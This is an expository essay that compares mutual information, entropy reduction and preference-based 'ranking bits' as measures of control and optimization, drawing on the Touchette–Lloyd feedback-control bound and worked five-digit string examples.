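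Taking the maximum over every distribution can make the limit much looser than a particular case requires. When the outcome can take only the values that the state can, B is never negative, because a uniform initial distribution already has the highest possible entropy. Touchette points out in his thesis that, for a given case, the maximum need cover only the initial distribution itself and the conditional distributions P(x|a). This gives a tighter limit, but calculating it requires knowing the policy.

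### The five-digit matching game

*Proof Explained* also considers a milder version of the same dynamics. If the action equals the state, the outcome is again 00000. Otherwise, the state does not change. A controller that sends 11111 turns 11111 into 00000 and leaves every other string unchanged.

In this matching game, a blind controller can reduce entropy by at most 1 bit. Under a fixed action, each initial state leads to only one outcome, so the entropy reduction equals the uncertainty about the initial state that remains once the outcome is known. An outcome of 00000 leaves at most two possible initial states, 00000 and the string that the action matches, and any other outcome leaves only one, so this uncertainty is at most 1 bit. A blind controller that always sends 11111 achieves the full 1 bit if the initial state is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111.

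Now suppose that all 32 strings are equally likely and that a sighted controller reads the first four digits. It sends those four digits followed by a 1, so its action carries 4 bits of information about the state. The action matches whenever the state ends in 1, which happens half the time. The state 00000 also counts as a success, because it stays where it is. The outcome is thus 00000 with probability 17/32, and each of the 15 other strings ending in 0 has probability 1/32. The final entropy is

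H(Y) = (17/32) · log(32/17) + (15/32) · 5 = 2.83 bits

and the entropy reduction is 5 − 2.83 = 2.17 bits. Subtracting the blind maximum of 1 bit, we can conclude only that the controller's action has at least 1.17 bits of information about the state, although the true figure is 4.

Most of the shortfall comes from the last step of the proof. Given the action, just two initial states are possible, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. The first stays as it is and the second becomes 00000. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome for 15 of the 16 actions. For the action 00001 it leaves none, because both possible states end up as 00000. The average is H(Y|A) = 15/16, or about 0.94 bits. Using this in place of H(Y) gives

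I(X;A) ≥ 5 − 0.94 − 1 = 3.06 bits

The improvement of 1.89 bits is I(Y;A). The remaining gap of 0.94 bits arises because 15 of the 16 actions don't reduce entropy on the two states that trigger them, while the blind maximum allows a reduction of 1 bit.

Testing the same policy on a different initial distribution can also strengthen the conclusion. If the state is equally likely to be any of the 16 strings ending in 1, the controller matches it every time. Entropy falls from 4 bits to zero, so by the theorem the mutual information is at least 3 bits. This bound applies only to the new distribution, because mutual information depends on the distribution of states as well as on the policy. In this example, the mutual information is actually 4 bits in both tests.

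The same policy gives different results in the harsher game, where a mismatch randomizes the state:

| After a mismatch | Initial states | ΔH | Blind maximum | Guaranteed information | True information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State unchanged | All 32 strings | 2.17 | 1 | 1.17 | 4 |
| State unchanged | 16 strings ending in 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| State randomized | All 32 strings | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 | 4 |
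| State randomized | 16 strings ending in 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With all 32 strings, the harsher game reduces entropy less but guarantees more information, because blind policies can no longer reduce entropy. Observing the actions wouldn't help, because every action gives the same distribution of outcomes, which makes I(Y;A) zero and H(Y|A) equal to H(Y). The whole gap of 2.48 bits comes from missing half the time, which raises entropy where a blind policy with a known state could have kept it constant.

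### Feedback as a zero-sum game

In their 2000 paper, Touchette and Lloyd called feedback control "essentially a zero sum game". They meant that each bit of information a controller gathers can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than control without information could. In his thesis, Touchette expressed the same limit in terms of states, with each bit of information at most halving the effective number that remain.

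The bookkeeping comes from the original proof, which uses physics. Touchette and Lloyd enclosed the system, the controller and the environment in a larger closed system whose total entropy never changes. Call everything outside the controlled system R before control and R′ afterwards. Conservation of the total then gives

ΔH = [ H(R′) − H(R) ] + I(X;R) − I(Y;R′)

The system's entropy can fall because the entropy of its surroundings rises, as when a refrigerator releases heat. It can also fall because the surroundings begin with information about the system and use it up. A blind controller can reduce entropy only in the first way. The last term has the same role as I(Y;A) in the later proof, since any correlation that remains afterwards has not been used to reduce entropy.

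The phrase "zero-sum" needs two qualifications. First, a controller can waste information, so a bit gathered doesn't always yield a bit of entropy reduction. Second, the one-for-one limit applies to the improvement over the blind maximum, which may belong to a different initial distribution. In the example with the strings 10101 and 11111, the best blind policy achieves an entropy reduction of −2.48 bits, and one bit of information raises this to 1 bit, an improvement of 3.48 bits.

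A controller may also need information just to keep entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd simulated such a case with the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with r·x(1 − x). With r at about 3.78 the sequence is chaotic, and a small range of possible values widens by a factor of about 1.5 at each step. The controller measured x and adjusted r slightly to hold the sequence near an unstable fixed point. Widening by a factor of 1.5 adds 0.59 bits of entropy, so the controller needs at least that much new information per step to keep the range constant. Equivalently, it can't hold x within a range narrower than 1.5 times the resolution of its sensor.

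Touchette and Lloyd ran about 10,000 trajectories for each of four target points, and none of the resulting ranges was narrower than the limit for its target. The results came close to the limit with a sensor that rounded x to a grid, and were noticeably worse with a sensor that had normally distributed noise. The blind term here, −0.59 bits, is an approximation that holds for ranges that are neither extremely small nor as wide as the whole interval. Touchette and Lloyd also assumed that the controller's small adjustments to r didn't change the rate of widening much.

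*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* extends this reasoning to noisy systems that a controller holds in a steady state. The controller must receive information at least as fast as entropy would begin to rise if control stopped. This comparison with the uncontrolled system is valid because the controller's action adds to whatever the system does by itself. For example, if a bit flips at random once a second on average and the controller must keep it at 0 for 70% of the time, the controller needs at least 0.49 bits of information per second. Unlike the blind maximum, this limit depends on the particular distribution the controller maintains.

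The controller that needs the least information sometimes flips the bit the wrong way, from 0 to 1. If it flipped the bit only when the bit was 1, every flip would reveal the state with certainty. Occasional wrong flips make its actions less informative about the state, and it compensates for them by correcting 1s faster.

### What an observed entropy reduction implies

Rearranged, the theorem gives a lower bound on information:

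I(X;A) ≥ ΔH − B

If a policy reduces entropy by more than the blind maximum, its actions must depend on the initial state. To conclude this, an observer needs to know the dynamics and the distributions of states before and after control, but doesn't need to see the actions. *Proof Explained* gives this as a reason to use H(Y) even though H(Y|A) yields a stronger result. An observer who knows which action the policy takes in each state can probably calculate the mutual information directly.

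The theorem implies nothing about information when the reduction is no larger than B. If a machine turns every string into 00000 whatever the controller does, entropy falls by 5 bits, but the best blind policy achieves the same reduction. Even an unused option can weaken the conclusion. Adding a reset button to the string machine raises B, the blind maximum, from 0 to 5 bits, which no controller can exceed. The proof involves only actions that the controller takes, so an observer who knows that it never pressed the button can leave the button out when calculating B, but an observer who sees only the states before and after can't.

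The bound also doesn't specify how the controller obtained its information. Touchette's thesis describes a controller that never measures the system but calculates the system's present state from earlier information. That controller still counts as sighted, because its actions correlate with the state. If a controller relies on a sensor alone, the sensor must supply at least as much information about the state as the actions contain, because processing a reading can't add any.

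The inference doesn't work in reverse, because a controller may have information and fail to use it, like the one that sends its two digits in the wrong places, or the information may be of no use with the available actions. Suppose the coin that lands heads three times in four is read by a sensor that is wrong a quarter of the time. If a controller turns the coin over whenever the sensor reads tails, its actions carry 0.14 bits of information about the coin. But half of the tails readings are wrong, so the controller turns heads to tails as often as tails to heads, and the entropy stays at 0.81 bits. No other way of responding to the sensor does better. *Proof Explained* notes that reducing entropy also requires actions suited to the dynamics, and asks whether a similar theorem could show that a policy models the dynamics as well as the state.

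The theorem also does not identify a goal, because entropy does not depend on which states remain. A controller that reliably produces the worst outcome can reduce entropy as much as one that reliably produces the best. Touchette and Lloyd chose entropy because they were interested in stability, and they acknowledged that other tasks call for other criteria. Someone who wants to mix a system would try to increase its entropy, and someone with a particular target distribution could minimise the relative entropy from it.

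## When the two counts give the same number

Ranking bits can equal entropy reduction, even though only ranking bits depend on which states remain after control. In a version of the string machine where the controller reads three digits instead of two, both also equal the information in the controller's action.

The machine draws one of the 32 five-digit strings, all equally likely. The controller reads the first three digits and sends them back followed by 00. The outcome is

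Y = X xor A

where xor ("exclusive or") gives 0 wherever the two strings have the same digit and 1 wherever they differ. If the draw is 10110, the controller sends 10100 and the outcome is 00010. The first three digits always become 0, and the last two stay as drawn. The preference ordering has just two levels: a string that begins with 000 is a success, and any other string is a failure. The default distribution is uniform, whichever blind policy we take as the baseline.

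- **Information.** Each of the eight possible actions leaves four possible draws, so I(X;A) = 5 − 2 = 3 bits.
- **Entropy reduction.** The outcome is one of four equally likely strings, so ΔH = 5 − 2 = 3 bits.
- **Ranking bits.** Four of the 32 strings are successes, so every success scores −log(4/32) = 3 bits.
- **Blind maximum.** This is still 0, because a fixed action only rearranges the strings.

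The Touchette–Lloyd inequality becomes 3 ≤ 0 + 3, so the controller reaches the limit. The information, the entropy reduction and the ranking bits all equal log(32/4) = 3, but the 4 has a different meaning in each. It is the number of draws that could have led to the action for information, the number of strings that can still occur for entropy, and the number of strings that are good enough for ranking bits.

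Touchette and Lloyd analysed a continuous controller that behaves the same way. Suppose a quantity is uniformly distributed over an 8-metre interval centred on zero. A sensor reports which of eight 1-metre cells contains it, and the controller subtracts the midpoint of that cell. The quantity ends up within half a metre of zero, so the information and the entropy reduction are both log(8/1) = 3 bits. The blind maximum is again zero, because shifting a distribution doesn't change its spread. Touchette and Lloyd did not rank the outcomes, but if success means landing within half a metre of zero, it has a default probability of 1/8 and therefore scores 3 bits.

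### Restricting a distribution to a set

Relative entropy connects ranking bits to entropy. Let Q be the default distribution and T the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Restricting Q to T means discarding every outcome outside T and scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1:

Q_T(y) = Q(y) / Q(T) for y in T, and 0 otherwise

Every outcome in T becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/Q(T). The relative entropy of the restricted distribution from the original is therefore

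D(Q_T||Q) = Σ Q_T(y) · log [ 1/Q(T) ] = −log Q(T)

with the sum over all y in T. This is the ranking score, and the identity holds for any default distribution, uniform or not. The same identity appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information projection and Large deviation* (2016), a chapter of lecture notes on the probabilities of rare events.

Restriction is also the smallest departure from the default that guarantees success. If P is any distribution that gives T probability 1, then

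D(P||Q) = D(P||Q_T) − log Q(T)

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when P is the restricted distribution. A process that always lands in T must therefore depart from the default by at least the ranking score. It departs by exactly that much if it leaves the relative probabilities within T unchanged, as the string machine's controller does by not touching the last two digits.

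To get from relative entropy to entropy reduction, we need a uniform default. If the default is uniform over N values, the relative entropy of the outcome Y is log N − H(Y). If the initial state X is also uniform over those values, H(X) = log N, so the relative entropy equals the entropy reduction, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y).

The full agreement therefore depends on these conditions:

- The initial state and the default are uniform.
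- No blind policy can reduce entropy.
- The controller uses all its information on the digits that the ordering ranks.
- The controller succeeds every time.
- All successful outcomes tie.

### A uniform initial state and default

Suppose each digit of the draw is independently zero with probability 3/4, and the default is what the machine produces without control. Each digit has 0.81 bits of entropy. A controller that reads the first three digits and sets them to zero has 2.43 bits of information and reduces entropy by 2.43 bits, so it still reaches the Touchette–Lloyd limit. But the default produces three leading zeros with probability 27/64, so success counts as only 1.25 bits of optimization.

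If the ordering instead favours strings that begin with 111, and the controller produces those, the information and the entropy reduction are still 2.43 bits. The score rises to 6 bits because three leading ones have a default probability of 1/64.

The controller could impose any of eight patterns on the first three digits, with scores ranging from 1.25 to 6 bits. The average score, weighted by how often the machine draws each pattern, is 2.43 bits. This equals the entropy of the three digits, because entropy is defined as the average of −log P over the patterns. The score depends on how improbable the imposed pattern is, while the entropy reduction is the same for all eight.

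In both versions, the score still equals the relative entropy from the default, because the last two digits keep their default probabilities. This equality also fails if the default is uniform. Three leading zeros then score 3 bits, but the relative entropy is 5 − 1.62 = 3.38 bits, because the last two digits are also unevenly distributed. The entropy reduction is still 2.43 bits.

### No blind entropy reduction

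*Measuring Optimization Power* has an example in which ranking bits equal entropy reduction but the controller needs no information. A switch saves the world if it is set to 1 and destroys it if set to 0, and nobody knows the current setting. Someone then forces the switch to 1. If both settings were equally likely, the result scores 1 bit and the switch loses 1 bit of entropy. Forcing the switch works whatever its initial setting, so it is a blind policy.

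By the second law of thermodynamics, the operation must release at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, for example as a photon of waste heat. Yudkowsky argued that nobody cares about the photon. He called the ranking score a system's "negentropy" (negative entropy) relative to a preference ordering. In that sense, things can become more orderly even though total physical entropy doesn't fall.

Touchette and Lloyd used almost the same example, but their controller can only leave a digit alone or flip it. Neither action merges the two states, so the controller has to know the digit to make the result certain. They pointed out that it wouldn't need this information if it could use an action that sends both states to the same state.

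| How the switch reaches 1 | Ranking bits | ΔH | Blind maximum | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force it to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Read it, then flip it if necessary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score and the entropy reduction are the same whether the controller forces the switch or reads and flips it, so you can't tell from either number which method it used. A controller that could force the switch but reads and flips it instead still scores 1 bit and reduces entropy by 1 bit, although the limit on its entropy reduction rises to 2 bits.

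### Information used on the ranked digits

Now suppose the initial state is uniform again and the controller still clears three digits, but the ordering depends only on the first two. A quarter of all strings begin with 00, so success scores 2 bits, while the information and the entropy reduction are both 3 bits. The controller used its third bit to clear a digit that doesn't affect the ordering. In the decomposition above, the relative entropy of 3 bits consists of the 2-bit score and 1 bit for the departure within T, because the third digit is always 0 instead of random.

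The controller could also waste the third bit without reducing entropy. Suppose it sends the first two digits in their own places and the third digit in the last place. The first two digits become 0 and the other three stay random, so both the score and the entropy reduction are 2 bits. The action still carries 3 bits of information about the draw, and the unused bit remains as a correlation between the action and the outcome.

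Touchette and Lloyd defined a controller's efficiency as the entropy reduction it achieves beyond open-loop control, divided by the information it has about the system. The controller that sends its third digit to the wrong place has an efficiency of 2/3. The one that clears an irrelevant digit has an efficiency of 1, because the definition doesn't involve a preference ordering.

The two counts agree again for both controllers if we consider only the first two digits. The action carries 2 bits of information about those digits, their entropy falls by 2 bits, and success counts as 2 bits of optimization. The counts agree because the digits in the string machine don't affect one another. If clearing the first digit required knowing the third, information about the third would be useful even though the ordering doesn't depend on it.

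### Success every time

Touchette and Lloyd also considered a controller with an unreliable sensor. The controller reads a single digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and flips the digit if the reading is 1. The outcome is 0 when the reading is correct and 1 when it is wrong. If 0 is the preferred outcome, it scores 1 bit and an outcome of 1 scores zero.

| Sensor error rate | Information | ΔH | Mean ranking bits |
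|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Information and entropy reduction agree at every error rate. The mean score equals them when the sensor is perfect and, by coincidence, at an error rate of about 77%, where all three are about 0.23 bits. When the sensor is wrong half the time, the controller does no better than chance but still averages half a bit, because successes due to luck receive full score. When the sensor is always wrong, the controller produces the worse outcome every time, but Touchette and Lloyd still counted it as optimal because it makes the outcome completely predictable.

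The excess of the mean score over the entropy reduction is less important when the target is small. Suppose an ordering has two levels, success has default probability q, and a process succeeds with probability p. Its mean score is p · log(1/q). An inequality in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes implies that

D(P||Q) ≥ p · log(1/q) − h(p)

where P is the distribution of the outcome and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Since h(p) is at most 1 bit, the entropy reduction can't be more than 1 bit below the mean score if the initial state and the default are uniform. For example, a process that hits a 100-bit target 99% of the time has a mean score of 99 bits and must reduce entropy by at least 98.9 bits. The inequality sets no upper limit on the entropy reduction, which can be much larger than the score, as it is with the sensor that is always wrong.

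An ordering that gives credit for partial success can also make the two counts nearly equal again. Suppose the machine draws 1,000 random binary digits and the controller tries to clear them all, using a sensor that misreads each digit independently a quarter of the time. The information and the entropy reduction are both about 189 bits, and about 750 digits end up as zeros. If strings with more zeros rank higher, a string with exactly 750 zeros scores about 193 bits, because a random string has at least 750 zeros with probability about 2^-193.

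The 4-bit difference grows much more slowly than the string, so the score per digit approaches 0.19 bits. This follows from a theorem in the MIT notes that, for long runs of independent draws, the score per draw for an average above some threshold equals the smallest relative entropy needed to move the expected value past that threshold. Here, the smallest change is from a fair coin to one that lands heads three times in four, which has a relative entropy of 0.19 bits. If the ordering instead counted only the string of 1,000 zeros as a success, the controller would almost never succeed, and its mean score would be practically zero.

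### Ties among the successful outcomes

In the original example, the controller leaves four equally likely strings, all ranked equally. Suppose the controller behaves as before, but we now rank those strings 00000, 00001, 00010, 00011 from best to worst, with all other strings still below them.

| Outcome | Share at least as good | Ranking bits |
|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 5 |
| 00001 | 2/32 | 4 |
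| 00010 | 3/32 | 3.42 |
| 00011 | 4/32 | 3 |

The mean score rises from 3 to about 3.85 bits. Information and entropy reduction stay at 3 bits, because neither depends on the ordering.

The additional 0.85 bits come from the two digits that the controller doesn't touch. Within the set of successes, the machine still draws at random from four strictly ranked strings, which scores 0.85 bits on average. The excess would be greater for a larger set of successes, but it can't exceed 1.44 bits, the limit on the average score of a random draw. This bound on the excess holds as long as the controller always succeeds and leaves the relative default probabilities within the set unchanged.

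The controller could make the best result certain by also reading and clearing the last two digits. Its information, entropy reduction and score would then all be 5 bits. Ties aren't necessary here because only one outcome can occur.

### Equality by construction and equality in special systems

The ranking score equals the relative entropy of restriction by construction, and under a uniform default that relative entropy equals the reduction in entropy. So when the initial state is uniform and the controller leaves some set of strings equally likely, anyone can make the score equal the entropy reduction by ranking exactly those strings at the top. If a controller always leaves 101 in the first three places, for example, an ordering that ranks strings starting with 101 highest gives it 3 ranking bits. Choosing the ordering this way after seeing the result guarantees the match, so the match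 is not evidence that the controller was aiming for 101.

Information and entropy reduction don't depend on the ordering or the default, so changing either choice can't make them equal. When the blind maximum is zero, they are equal only if the controller reaches the Touchette–Lloyd limit, which depends on the dynamics and the policy. A controller can reach this limit without a corresponding ranking score. For example, the controller that subtracts half of a noisy reading from a normally distributed quantity reaches it with half a bit of information. The quantity can still end up anywhere on the line, so any two-level ordering that makes success certain scores it at zero bits.

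## When the two counts come apart

When one of the conditions for agreement fails, information, entropy reduction and ranking bits can differ by up to 5 bits, even for five-digit strings.

The default is uniform in every case here. Unless stated otherwise, the draw is also uniform, 00000 is the best string, and the other 31 tie for last. Reaching 00000 scores 5 bits and anything else scores zero, so a policy's mean score is 5 bits times its probability of ending at 00000. An uncontrolled machine ends there with probability 1/32, so it averages 5/32, or about 0.16 bits.

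### A reset needs no information

Suppose the machine has a button that turns every string into 00000, and the controller presses it on every run. The outcome is always the best string, which scores 5 bits. Entropy falls from 5 bits to zero, so ΔH is also 5 bits. But the controller does the same thing whatever the machine draws, so I(X;A) = 0.

This case violates the condition that no blind policy can reduce entropy. Touchette and Lloyd call such an action many-to-one, because it sends several initial states to the same outcome. This action raises the blind maximum to 5 bits, and the Touchette–Lloyd inequality becomes 5 ≤ 5 + 0.

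Suppose there are 32 buttons, each of which forces a different string. A controller that presses one at random averages 0.16 bits, while one that always presses the button for 00000 scores 5 bits every time. Somebody had to find out which button that was, but I(X;A) counts only knowledge of the state, and this is knowledge of the dynamics, which stay the same from run to run.

What counts as state and what counts as dynamics depends on how we set up the model. If someone rewired the buttons at random before each run, the wiring would be part of the initial state. A controller that still found the button for 00000 every time would then have 5 bits of information about the wiring.

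The reset must also release at least 5 bits of entropy elsewhere, which at room temperature corresponds to about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. This minimum depends on ΔH, not on the preference ordering. A button that forces 11111 scores zero bits of optimization, but it has the same minimum because it also reduces entropy by 5 bits.

### Information that changes nothing

In the matching game, a string turns into 00000 if the controller sends an exact copy of it, and otherwise stays as it is. Suppose a controller reads all five digits and sends the opposite of each. If the machine draws 01100, for example, the controller sends 10011. The two strings never match, so the outcome is always the original draw.

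Each draw leads to a different action, so I(X;A) = 5 bits, the maximum. But all 32 outcomes remain equally likely, so ΔH = 0. The mean score is 0.16 bits, the same as without control. A blind controller that always sends 11111 scores higher, because it succeeds when the machine draws 11111 or 00000. It averages 10/32, or about 0.31 bits, and reduces entropy by 0.06 bits.

Here the controller fails to use its information. All 5 bits remain as a correlation between action and outcome, since reversing every digit of the action gives the outcome. The action therefore records the string without affecting it.

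The same policy has different effects under other dynamics:

| Dynamics | Outcome | I(X;A) | ΔH | Mean ranking bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | The original draw | 5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Matching game in which a mismatch randomises the string | Any string except 00000 | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| String machine | 11111 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When a mismatch randomises the string, the outcome is equally likely to be any of the 31 strings other than 00000. The controller has used complete knowledge of the draw to guarantee that it never gets the best string. The action no longer reveals the outcome either, so the information doesn't even show up as a correlation between the two.

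In the string machine, the controller's string specifies which digits to flip. Flipping only the zeros always produces 11111. This policy, which achieved nothing in the matching game, reduces entropy by 5 bits here and reaches the Touchette–Lloyd limit. Its outcome-ranking score is still zero because 11111 ties for last, but it would be 5 bits on every run if 11111 were the best outcome.

Mutual information can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the state and the action. It also can't distinguish the reversed string from an exact copy, since both carry 5 bits about the draw. In the matching game, though, the exact copy always produces 00000, so the entropy reduction and the score are both 5 bits. If a machine ignored the controller, no amount of information about the draw would change either number.

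### The same entropy reduction under different goals

A policy's ranking score depends on which outcomes someone prefers, but its entropy reduction does not. In the matching game, the controller that reads four digits and sends them followed by a 1 has 4 bits of information and reduces entropy by 2.17 bits. The outcome is 00000 with probability 17/32, and each of the other 15 strings ending in 0 has probability 1/32.

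| Preference ordering | Chance of a best outcome | Mean ranking bits | Mean without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 best, the rest tied | 17/32 | 2.66 | 0.16 |
| 11111 best, the rest tied | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 00000 worst, the rest tied | 15/32 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The policy makes 00000 seventeen times as likely as without control. This helps someone who wants 00000 and harms someone with either of the other two goals. The unmet condition is that the controller succeeds every time, and how often it succeeds depends on what counts as success.

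In the matching game, no controller can do better than leaving the string alone if the goal is to get 11111 or avoid 00000. A string can only stay as it is or become 00000, so no action can turn another string into 11111 or get rid of 00000. Touchette and Lloyd call a system controllable at a given state if, for every possible outcome, some action can take the system there. The matching game doesn't meet this condition, but the string machine meets it at every state because its controller can flip any combination of digits.

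The controller that sends the opposite of every digit is therefore optimal for both goals, because it never changes anything. A blind controller that always sends 00000 does equally well.

When 00000 is the worst string, the score hardly reflects the harm done by the four-digit policy. The machine avoids 00000 in 97% of runs without control and in 47% with the policy, yet the mean score falls by only about 0.02 bits. Since the other 31 of the 32 strings are equally good, even a controller that always avoided 00000 would score only −log(31/32), or 0.046 bits. Ranking bits are a poor measure of failure to meet a goal that nearly every outcome satisfies, such as avoiding one particular disaster.

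If we reverse the ordering so that 00000 ranks best, the same policy scores 2.66 bits, which shows how strongly it steers towards the string the person wants to avoid.

The policy's mean score ranges from zero to 3.62 bits, depending on the ordering. The maximum comes from ranking 00000 first, followed by the other 15 strings ending in 0, without ties. If all 16 strings ending in 0 tie for best instead, the policy succeeds every time, but its score is only 1 bit. The remaining 1.17 bits of entropy reduction come from making 00000 much more likely than the others, which makes no difference to someone who values all 16 equally.

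### Success with rising entropy

A controller can also achieve a good outcome while making the state less predictable. Suppose the eight strings that begin with 00 tie for best, the other 24 tie for last, and everyone knows the machine starts at 11111. The controller presses a button that sets the first two digits to 0 and randomises the other three, so each of the eight best strings is equally likely.

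A uniform default gives these strings a total probability of 1/4, so every outcome scores 2 bits. But entropy rises from zero to 3 bits, so ΔH = −3. The initial state never varies, so the action carries no information about it and I(X;A) is zero.

This time the initial state isn't uniform. If the machine had started with a uniform draw, the same button would have reduced entropy from 5 bits to 3, and ΔH would have equalled the score of 2 bits. The formula for entropy in terms of relative entropy explains the difference. If U is the uniform distribution, and P_X and P_Y are the distributions before and after control, then

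ΔH = D(P_Y||U) − D(P_X||U)

Here the result is 2 − 5 = −3. Entropy reduction measures how much further the distribution is from uniform after control than before. The ranking score compares the outcome with the default, without adjusting for where the system started.

Under this ordering, the score also doesn't depend on predictability within the set of best strings. If the controller could turn 11111 into 00000 with certainty, ΔH would be zero instead of −3, but the score would still be 2 bits.

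Touchette and Lloyd would regard the randomising button as imprecise. They call an action one-to-many if it can send one state to several outcomes. For them, loss of control is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when both the initial state and the action are known. Here that loss is 3 bits, but a person who is indifferent among the eight best strings loses nothing from the randomness.

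The score of 2 bits depends on using a uniform default even though the initial state is known. A uniform default would be reasonable if, for example, the alternative to the controller were setting all five digits at random. If the alternative were to leave the machine alone, it would stay at 11111 and never reach a best string, so the default probability of success would be zero and the score infinite.

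### A lucky guess

Suppose the draw is uniform again, 00000 is the only best string, and a controller in the matching game sends 11111 on every run without looking at the draw. On one run, the machine happens to draw 11111. The strings match, so the outcome is 00000 and the run scores 5 bits.

The policy has no information about the draw. It reduces entropy by only 0.06 bits but averages 0.31 ranking bits, half of which come from runs where the machine draws 00000 and the guess makes no difference.

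Like the four-digit policy, the guesser doesn't meet the condition of succeeding every time. When a controller always succeeds and all successes tie, every run has the same score, so any single run's score equals the policy's average. The guesser scores 5 bits in one run out of 16 and zero in the rest, so no run's score is close to its average.

Scores are never negative, which limits how misleading a high score can be. A policy that averages m bits can score b bits or more in at most a fraction m/b of its runs. The guesser averages 0.3125 bits, so it can score 5 bits or more in at most 0.3125/5 = 1/16 of its runs, which is exactly how often it succeeds.

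A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined rerunning the universe many times from the moment of their birth. They might have exerted a trillion bits of optimization in this life but average only a million across the reruns, so judging their power by this life alone would be a serious mistake. By the limit above, at most one life in a million could reach a trillion bits.

### Single outcomes and ensembles

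Unlike the guesser, a copier reads all five digits and sends an exact copy. When the machine draws 11111, both controllers send 11111 and get 00000, so the ranking score is 5 bits for both. But I(X;A) is zero for the guesser and 5 bits for the copier. An observer who sees only this run can't tell which controller produced it, because the two differ only in what they would have sent if the machine had drawn another string.

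Ranking bits apply to a single outcome, given an ordering and a default distribution, but mutual information and entropy reduction apply only to an ensemble, meaning a set of possible runs with a probability for each. In their simulations of chaotic maps, Touchette and Lloyd calculated entropy reduction from histograms of many trajectories' positions. They also described the aim of control in terms of an ensemble, as confining a system's possible states to a small set when it starts from a wide range of conditions.

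The runs in an ensemble don't all have to happen. As Touchette and Lloyd explained in 2000, the probabilities can also represent an unknown environment, noisy inputs or parts of the dynamics that the model leaves out. A controller that runs only once can therefore have 5 bits of mutual information with the state, as long as its action would have varied with the state in the right way.

One can assign an information value to a single pair of state and action by taking one logarithm from the sum that defines mutual information:

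log [ P(x,a) / (P(x) P(a)) ]

If the draw and the action are both 11111, this gives zero bits for the guesser and 5 bits for the copier. But calculating it requires P(a), the probability of the action across all draws, which depends on how the controller behaves on other runs. A ranking score also requires a probability distribution, but it uses the default one, which doesn't depend on the policy being judged.

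The value for a single pair can also be negative. If a sensor reads one random binary digit and is wrong a quarter of the time, the value is 0.58 bits when the reading is correct and −1 bit when it is wrong. The average here is 0.19 bits, and the average cannot be negative under any policy.

A single run can also make an informed controller look ineffective. If the machine draws 10110, the controller that reads four digits sends 10111 and misses. The run scores zero, although the policy has 4 bits of information about the draw. A blind controller that always sent 10111 would have produced the same run.

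Repeated runs can distinguish luck from information. The guesser succeeds with probability 1/16, so each success favours the copier over the guesser by 16 to 1, and five successes in a row favour it by about a million to 1. An observer who doesn't know which policies are possible can use the Touchette–Lloyd bound. After 100 consecutive independent successes, the observer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3%. If so, the outcome has at most about 0.34 bits of entropy, and ΔH is at least 4.65 bits. The blind maximum in the matching game is 1 bit, so the controller must have at least 3.6 bits of information.

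Some goals concern only the probability distribution over outcomes. A new deck of cards comes in a known order, and a dealer who shuffles it thoroughly raises its entropy from zero to about 226 bits. The dealer wants the order to be unpredictable but doesn't prefer one order to another, so all orders tie and every shuffle scores zero ranking bits. The increase in entropy, however, directly measures the dealer's success.

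### The five cases compared

The scores in this table are averages over runs, except where marked. The default is uniform throughout.

| Case | I(X;A) | ΔH | Ranking bits | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to the best string | 0 | 5 | 5 | No blind entropy reduction |
| Opposite of every digit, matching game | 5 | 0 | 0.16, as without control | Information put to use |
| Four-digit policy, 00000 best | 4 | 2.17 | 2.66 | Success every time |
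| Four-digit policy, 11111 best | 4 | 2.17 | 0 | Success every time |
| Four-digit policy, 00000 worst | 4 | 2.17 | 0.02 | Success every time |
| Known bad string spread over eight best ones | 0 | −3 | 2 | Uniform initial state |
| Blind guess of 11111, matching game | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 (5 on a lucky run) | Success every time |

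## Which quantity needs a preference ordering

Ranking bits require a preference ordering as well as a default distribution. The Touchette–Lloyd inequality requires no ordering, because the initial distribution, the policy and the dynamics determine every term in it.

*Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, treats optimization as movement up an ordering of states over time. The ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving up, but to say that one system optimizes more strongly than another, we typically need something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function. For instance, if more zeros are better, a string that changes from 00110 to 00100 has moved up. To say that its score has risen from 1 bit to 2.42 bits, we also need a default distribution, in this case a uniform one.

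### What renaming leaves unchanged

Neither entropy nor mutual information can tell success from failure. The argument has three premises:

1. Giving every outcome a new name, with no two outcomes sharing one, changes neither the entropy nor the mutual information.
2. Exchanging the names of the best and worst outcomes is a renaming of this kind.
3. A quantity that can tell success from failure must change when the best and worst outcomes change places.

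The first premise follows from the formulas. H(Y) is a sum over outcomes, and renaming them only changes the order of the terms. I(X;A) doesn't involve the outcome. The blind maximum is computed from H(X) and H(Y) for each action and initial distribution, so renaming outcomes doesn't change it or the inequality as a whole.

The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. Giving a length in centimetres instead of metres raises its entropy by log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, both before and after control, so ΔH doesn't change. A mirror reflection, which swaps the largest and smallest values, doesn't change either entropy.

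The third premise doesn't require a machine that can produce both outcomes. In the matching game, no controller can force the string 11111. We can keep the same machine and swap the preferences. Two people with opposite preferences who watch the same runs will calculate the same ΔH, even though only one of them is pleased.

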